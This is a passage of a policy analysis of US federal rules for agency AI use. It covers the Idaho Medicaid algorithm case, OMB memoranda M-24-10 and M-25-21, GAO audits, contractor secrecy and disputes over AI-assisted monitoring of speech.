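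The ACLU of Idaho announced that the judge had found the publisher's policy unconstitutional, but Dale found, more cautiously, that all or part of the manual "may be" necessary once someone receives notice of a cut. The plaintiffs had asked for copies only for people who requested one after a cut. Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* that the state could agree a plan for limited disclosure, provide independent assessors who had the manual, or find a different tool. The publisher had already refused disclosure "under any circumstances", and its contract had expired on 30 June.

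### What Eppink asked for

Eppink's team spent more than $40,000 on experts and over 2,000 hours on legal work to win the 2016 ruling and the settlement. He argued that lawsuits like this cannot replace regulation for poor families in other states. He wanted federal agencies to write and enforce rules for automated systems in the programmes they fund. The rules would cover simple formulas as well as generative AI, and would specify when an agency should not automate a decision.

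Eppink put involving affected people first, as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights did. He admitted that he had repeatedly missed problems his clients experienced every day. But the Idaho case also shows that consultation alone can achieve little. The settlement required the state to involve programme participants. They and others stressed at a meeting that the new assessment must be transparent, but the state still chose one with a confidential manual.

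Eppink also wanted agencies to tell people about automated systems and let them opt out or ask an informed human to check the result. But opting out only helps if the alternative is better. Idaho's human managers had no written standards, so their decisions were hard to predict or contest.

The case most strongly supports independent audits, both before a system starts and while it runs. The experts' bill was tiny compared with the $30 million a year at stake, and a competent audit could have found the missing records before anyone lost care. Eppink wanted these audits to cover civil rights as well as accuracy. According to Gibson Dunn, he warned senators that even a system that works as designed may rely on data distorted by years of discrimination.

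People would have a right to sue if these protections failed. Trade secrets could never override due process, and the public would have access to the same information about a system as the government. On trade secrets, Eppink cited a federal court in Texas that had considered a secret formula for judging teachers in Houston. According to the court, a contractor could keep its formula secret, but a public agency could not use it for high-stakes decisions if the secrecy denied people minimum due process.

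### Siegel and Paul on speech

Paul also objected to secret government systems, but his main concern was their use against political dissent. Gibson Dunn reports that he called it "a mistake to concentrate on the technology and not the concentration of power". He supported government use of AI if it respected fundamental rights. In the article *The government is colluding with social media platforms to censor Americans*, Paul described AI as "not inherently malicious".

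In *Keep Artificial Intelligence Out of Government Surveillance*, Paul (2023) began his argument with the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that in 1976 exposed secret programmes against Martin Luther King Jr. and others. Software now lets agencies search far more speech than their staff could read. If officials can also decide what counts as disinformation, they can treat criticism as a threat, and private contractors can help hide the work. WUKY's *Sen. Paul issues dire warning about government use of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that in his opening statement at the hearing, Paul referred to George Orwell and accused the government of using taxpayers' money to monitor and censor them.

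Siegel, an Army veteran and senior editor at the magazine *Tablet*, submitted *A Guide to Understanding the Hoax of the Century* (Siegel, 2023), an essay he had published there in March. It begins with Senator Joseph McCarthy, who claimed in 1950 to have a list of 205 communists in the State Department and changed the number to 57 the next day. The accusation was powerful even though nobody could check the list. Siegel argued that "disinformation" had become a similar charge, whose meaning those in power could change as they liked. The "hoax" of his title is the information war itself, according to Hidden Forces' podcast page *Understanding the Hoax of the Century*. Siegel told senators that the danger of government using AI to suppress speech could not be overstated, and warned them against copying China's system of social control.

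*Dr. Paul Warns of Threat to Freedom of Thought and Expression* (2023), from Senator Rand Paul's office, summarises his exchange with Siegel. Paul said the government could not define disinformation at home without violating the First Amendment. Siegel agreed that it should not use AI to limit protected speech. Paul's point is strong when officials want lawful posts removed, since the First Amendment protects many false statements. It is weaker against research or officials' public corrections of false claims.

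Paul set out most of his examples in an op-ed nine days after the hearing. He said intelligence agencies had collected messages between video-game players, the Department of Homeland Security had tracked the live locations of people in the Black Lives Matter movement, and the Drug Enforcement Administration had covertly watched people protesting the killing of George Floyd. According to Sawlani, Paul told the committee that activists on both the right and the left had been targets. These allegations are serious, but Paul did not say that the agencies had used AI in any of the three cases or removed anyone's speech.

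Other examples did involve software for analysing speech. Paul counted more than 500 federal contracts and grants related to misinformation or disinformation since 2020. One went to a company whose algorithm detects online controversies and flags "potentially opinion-shifting" material. He also said the Defense and State Departments had paid for automated tools to monitor and suppress debate about vaccines and the origins of COVID-19. The total does not show how many projects used AI or dealt with Americans' speech, and Paul's op-ed did not identify any post that one of these tools had removed. He complained that social media platforms had censored people for comparing natural immunity with vaccination, but did not show that government AI was involved.

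At a hearing that September, Paul also cited a request for proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Ranking Member Paul Opening Remarks* (Paul, 2023) quoted its aim of learning how "digitally authoritarian regimes" repress their people online. The project appeared to be a study of censorship abroad. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Dr. Paul Highlights Government Collusion with Social Media Platforms to Censor Americans* described another of his examples that was closer to his argument, a Defense Department programme begun in 2021 to develop AI that would help social media platforms moderate more content. A private platform can generally remove lawful posts, so the constitutional question is whether officials pressured it to do so, an issue that reached the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

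Techdirt's *Rand Paul Loses The Plot* (2023) called Paul's concerns "disconnected from reality" and described badly written AI regulation as a more legitimate worry for free speech. Nina Jankowicz, who had led the Department of Homeland Security's Disinformation Governance Board, told a House subcommittee that the wider theory of a network of censors was a fiction that had profoundly affected her life (*Censorship-Industrial Complex*, 2025). Both responses dispute the claim of organised censorship. Paul's worry about monitoring is easier to defend, and people who disagreed with him on much else shared it. He quoted the ACLU's complaint that the Biden administration was quietly expanding programmes to watch what people said on social media.

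Paul also distrusted the officials whom Parker and Ho wanted to appoint. In July 2023, the committee took up the AI LEAD Act, a bill to put a chief AI officer in each agency. The Washington Times (2023) reported Paul's objection that the people appointed to protect privacy would be "the same people who think it's OK to take down constitutionally protected speech". The committee approved the bill despite his objection.

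## Where the witnesses parted: enforcement, contractors' secrets and forbidden uses

In their written testimony, Parker, Ho and Ariga relied on officials inside government to oversee AI, while Eppink wanted the people it harmed to be able to sue. They did not debate this difference at the hearing, and the two approaches are compatible. An agency with good officials should face fewer lawsuits, and the threat of a lawsuit gives those officials more influence over their colleagues. But the rules OMB eventually wrote rely almost entirely on the officials.

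### Officers or rights that people can enforce

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), OMB's overdue memorandum of March 2024, set minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put them in place. Those that could not had to request an extension by 15 October, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

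On 3 April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, replaced the 2024 rules with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He kept much of the structure but merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact", and narrowed the test for what belongs in it. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the 2024 rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 rules cover AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services.

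Suppose a program ranks job applicants and an official reads the ranking before choosing whom to hire. The ranking probably influenced the choice, but the official can say it was not a principal basis.

M-25-21 presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits, allocating care under public insurance, detecting fraud, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An agency can set aside the presumption if an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why a use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact.

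The table lists the seven safeguards that high-impact uses need, alongside counts from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. The counts are an unofficial tally of the agencies' 2025 inventories, which OMB combined into one file.

| Safeguard | What the agency must do | High-impact uses reporting it in place, out of 445 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before use, in a way that reflects real conditions | 45 |
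| Impact assessment | Weigh the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, and have someone who did not develop the system review the assessment | 37 |
| Monitoring | Watch for harmful changes once the system is running | 40 |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and act on it | 45 |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe | 37 |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | 16 |
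| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | 47 |

M-24-10 had gone further in ways that mattered to Eppink. It directed agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. M-25-21 imposes no general duty to do either and mentions opting out only for pilot projects. A right to appeal is less useful to someone who does not know that AI was involved, which was one of Peters's original concerns.

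The counts in the table are low partly because they include systems not yet deployed. For about 71% of the 445, the agency left the fields blank, though the safeguards may still exist. The tally also appears to omit updates from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which completed the entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses in April 2026. Even if all 90 had every safeguard, agencies would report any given safeguard for fewer than a third of the 445. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required information. These figures measure what agencies have reported, and nobody appears to have published the share of systems that actually comply.

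### Fewer uses in the strictest category

The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses of AI at 41 agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributes part of the growth to NASA, whose total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects. High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the uses at all agencies. In 2024, under the older test, 351 uses (16.5%) counted as rights- or safety-impacting.

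Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the two years by agency and name. Of those in the stricter categories in 2024, 175 kept that status and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The new test therefore left the status of most of these uses unchanged, but it let agencies remove some sensitive ones from the stricter category. Another category in the inventory contains 110 uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not.

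Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update. MeriTalk's earlier *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a finished impact assessment.

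Only an agency's chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard the agency cannot meet, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Waivers have been rare. One of the few that FedScoop found covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool was not labelled high-impact. Agencies need waivers less when they can decide that a system is not high-impact.

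This gives the chief AI officers a great deal of discretion, and the administration also wants them to promote AI. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk calls them "change agents and AI advocates". Parker, by then at OSTP, welcomed the 2025 memoranda, saying they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025).

The Office of Personnel Management went further in August 2026. Madison Alder's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (FedScoop, 2026) reports the office's advice that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. The office reasoned that an official who independently checks the data and logic supplies a separate justification for the decision. It believed that cautious agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and it reminded them that the label does not prohibit a tool. Quinn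 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job. What happened in Idaho is a reason not to assume that staff will check the data and logic.

The hiring advice also shows that M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026. OMB does not appear to have replaced it by early December.

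### What auditors can and cannot do

Someone harmed by a federal system cannot sue merely because the agency ignored M-25-21. A footnote states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". People can still sue under the Constitution, as the Idaho plaintiffs did, or under discrimination laws, but they have to show that the agency violated one of them. The memorandum would not normally have covered Idaho's budget tool, because a state Medicaid programme is not a federal agency. Eppink had asked for rules that also covered state programmes receiving federal money.

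GAO is an outside check, but it cannot force an agency to act. In December 2023, it reported on 23 large civilian agencies and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Twenty of the 23 had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of those lists were comprehensive. Two lists included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Ten agencies had met all the requirements GAO checked, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

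GAO also found that OSTP had never told agencies which of them had to publish plans for regulating AI, which is why Ho's team had to estimate the number. OSTP rejected GAO's recommendation to circulate a list of those agencies. By May 2024, OMB had issued most of the guidance GAO wanted but had not given agencies a template for their plans.

More recent audits found similar problems. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026. That same month, GAO reported that the IRS, whose audit selection had troubled Peters, had 126 active uses of AI. About half of them, 65, were not public because they were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

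So far, this record supports Eppink on enforcement. Agencies have appointed officers and produced plans, which OMB can easily check, but they have been much slower to document the safeguards that protect individuals. Lawsuits can also be slow, and the Idaho plaintiffs needed years of legal work to get results. The best evidence would be how many people contest an AI-assisted decision, how many win and how long it takes. If agencies corrected most errors quickly, the case for a new right to sue would be weaker.

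### A supplier's secrets

Eppink put due process above trade secrets and wanted the public to know whatever the government knew about a system. In his written testimony, Ho treated purchasing mainly as a matter of skill and contract design. This contrast, too, comes from their statements, not a debate between them. Eppink and Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, called for the government to develop its own tools, while Ho argued for buying from American firms under better contracts.

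A system built in-house can still be secret. A state employee, for example, created Idaho's secret formulas. Building in-house would prevent suppliers from withholding the details, but people would still need a right to see them.

It would also require staff whom many agencies lack. Peters said in September 2023 that agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* estimated that agencies had developed about half of the uses in the 2024 inventory themselves. Brookings found that in 2025 contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies reported how the tool was developed. The split was roughly even for projects still in development. Agencies may be building more of their newer tools themselves, or they may be able to build prototypes but need companies to turn them into working services.

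Peters made his remark at a hearing on purchasing, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024). Rayid Ghani, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that designing an AI system involves hundreds or even thousands of choices that determine how it behaves, and that agencies too often leave these to the developer. He wanted agencies to define the problem and their goals before buying, ask for evidence that a product met those goals, and start from common contract templates, which he said did not exist at the time.

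Ghani's argument shows a weakness in Eppink's demand for equal access. Giving the public everything the government has will not help much if the government never obtained information about how a product works, so the government has to secure that information in the contract first.

In its September 2024 memorandum on purchasing, M-24-18, OMB told agencies to obtain enough documentation from suppliers to manage the risks and to avoid depending on a single company. M-25-22 replaced it in April 2025. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the newer memorandum requires contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and lock-in (difficulty changing suppliers). Agencies should also find out early whether a product is likely to have a high-impact use, and tell bidders what they will have to disclose.

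These rules improve the government's access more than the citizen's. M-25-21 describes how an agency can test a product whose code, model and data it cannot see. The agency can ask the product questions and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and collect the results. Such testing can reveal many errors, but it may not explain why one person lost a benefit. Agencies must share custom-made code across government and, where practicable, publish it, unless a contract prevents them, so a supplier can keep its code secret by negotiating such a contract.

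GAO studied 13 purchases in depth and found that agencies often struggled to get what they needed. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed had trouble settling who owned data and intellectual property. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share the output of its damage-assessment tool with other federal and state bodies because it had not bought the necessary rights. It also used an existing contract for a planning tool to save time, and then could not make the supplier test the tool after the award. The 13 purchases were not a representative sample, but they show that decisions made before signing a contract can limit an agency years later.

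Another memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), calls for more documents on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is mainly meant to keep political bias out of government models. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that suppliers must describe how they trained a model and reduced its risks, and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias. These documents would help a buyer compare products, but they would not show someone the reasons for a decision in their own case.

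Peters and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, tried to put stronger purchasing rules into law with the PREPARED for AI Act, introduced in June 2024. The bill would have required agencies to classify the risks of AI before buying it, and contracts to cover data ownership, privacy and civil rights. The committee approved it that July, but it lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. OMB can rewrite or withdraw its memoranda without Congress's approval.

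The two senators later requested GAO's 2026 study, which recommended that four agencies collect and share lessons from their AI purchases, including contract clauses that work. All four agreed. A standard clause could reconcile Ho's approach with Eppink's by letting a company keep its product secret from competitors while requiring it to release whatever a person needed to contest a decision. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, took a similar position in 2024 when it asked senators not to let trade secrets interfere with transparency in health care. If suppliers accepted such a clause without large price increases, the practical case for secrecy would be weak. If they refused, courts would have to decide whether agencies could use their products for such decisions.

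### Uses to forbid

Siegel and Paul thought the government should not use AI to limit protected speech at all. Parker's written testimony called for oversight in proportion to risk, which normally means allowing a dangerous use if an agency can make it safe enough. Neither side challenged the other's view at the hearing.

M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact uses includes the "blocking, removal, hiding, or limitation of the reach of protected speech", and M-24-10 had a similar entry. Under either memorandum, an agency could in principle use AI to limit lawful speech once it had the required safeguards in place, though the First Amendment would still forbid most such uses.

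Social media monitoring by law enforcement is on the same list, so it needs safeguards only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. A program that picks which accounts an analyst should read might not meet that test. The safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems, so some of the monitoring that Paul worried about most is outside the rules.

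Bans can work alongside a risk-based system. The PREPARED for AI Act would have barred agencies from using AI to score people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour, or to infer their political opinions from biometric data and take action against them. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security prohibited using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech.

At the September 2023 hearing, Paul could cite a new ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing social media companies into removing posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. He feared that AI would make such pressure far more efficient.

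The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024. The majority held that the two states and five individuals who had sued lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future pressure, they had to show that particular officials had probably caused a platform to restrict their posts and were likely to do so again. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate content, and some had begun doing so before the officials contacted them. The court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law, so the case did not settle Paul's charge.

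The decision did expose a practical difficulty in enforcing a ban. A person whose post disappears rarely knows who asked for its removal, and would find it even harder to learn that government software had flagged it. If people must trace each step to enforce a ban, it may protect very few of them.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "ending federal censorship". It barred officials from taking part in conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge the speech of "any American citizen", and it ordered an investigation of the previous four years. This addressed Paul's complaint about pressure on platforms. But the Constitution already prohibited the conduct that the order barred, and the order did not ban monitoring or give anyone a right to sue.

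Monitoring continued, with foreigners as a main target. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas. In October, three labour unions sued, arguing that such surveillance had frightened their members out of speaking online. The administration responds that it has to screen for supporters of terrorism and that nobody is entitled to a visa. Governments have wide powers over who may enter, and a public post can be relevant evidence of a threat. The issue is harder when the post is lawful political speech by someone already living in the country.

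William Young, a federal judge in Boston, considered that question in *AAUP v. Rubio*. He ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation because of their pro-Palestinian speech. Testimony in the case described analysts researching thousands of names, most of them from a private website called Canary Mission. The case is therefore good evidence that the government punished speech, but weaker evidence that AI was responsible.

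The Department of Homeland Security also uses AI to sort tips from the public and examine data from mobile devices, according to FedScoop. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that reports described some contractors' tools as very intrusive. The department had not released an updated inventory by the April 2026 deadline, so outsiders had little way to judge its safeguards.

Paul and Siegel's case for a ban is strongest when AI is used to suppress lawful speech, because the government has almost no legitimate need to do that and safeguards would not make it acceptable. The case for banning all monitoring of public posts is weaker, since the same software can find a threat of violence or a critic of the president. A workable rule would have to depend on the monitoring's purpose and consequences. For example, it could forbid agencies to single people out for lawful opinions.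 To check whether it worked, Congress or the courts would need records of whom the software flagged, why, and what officials did next.
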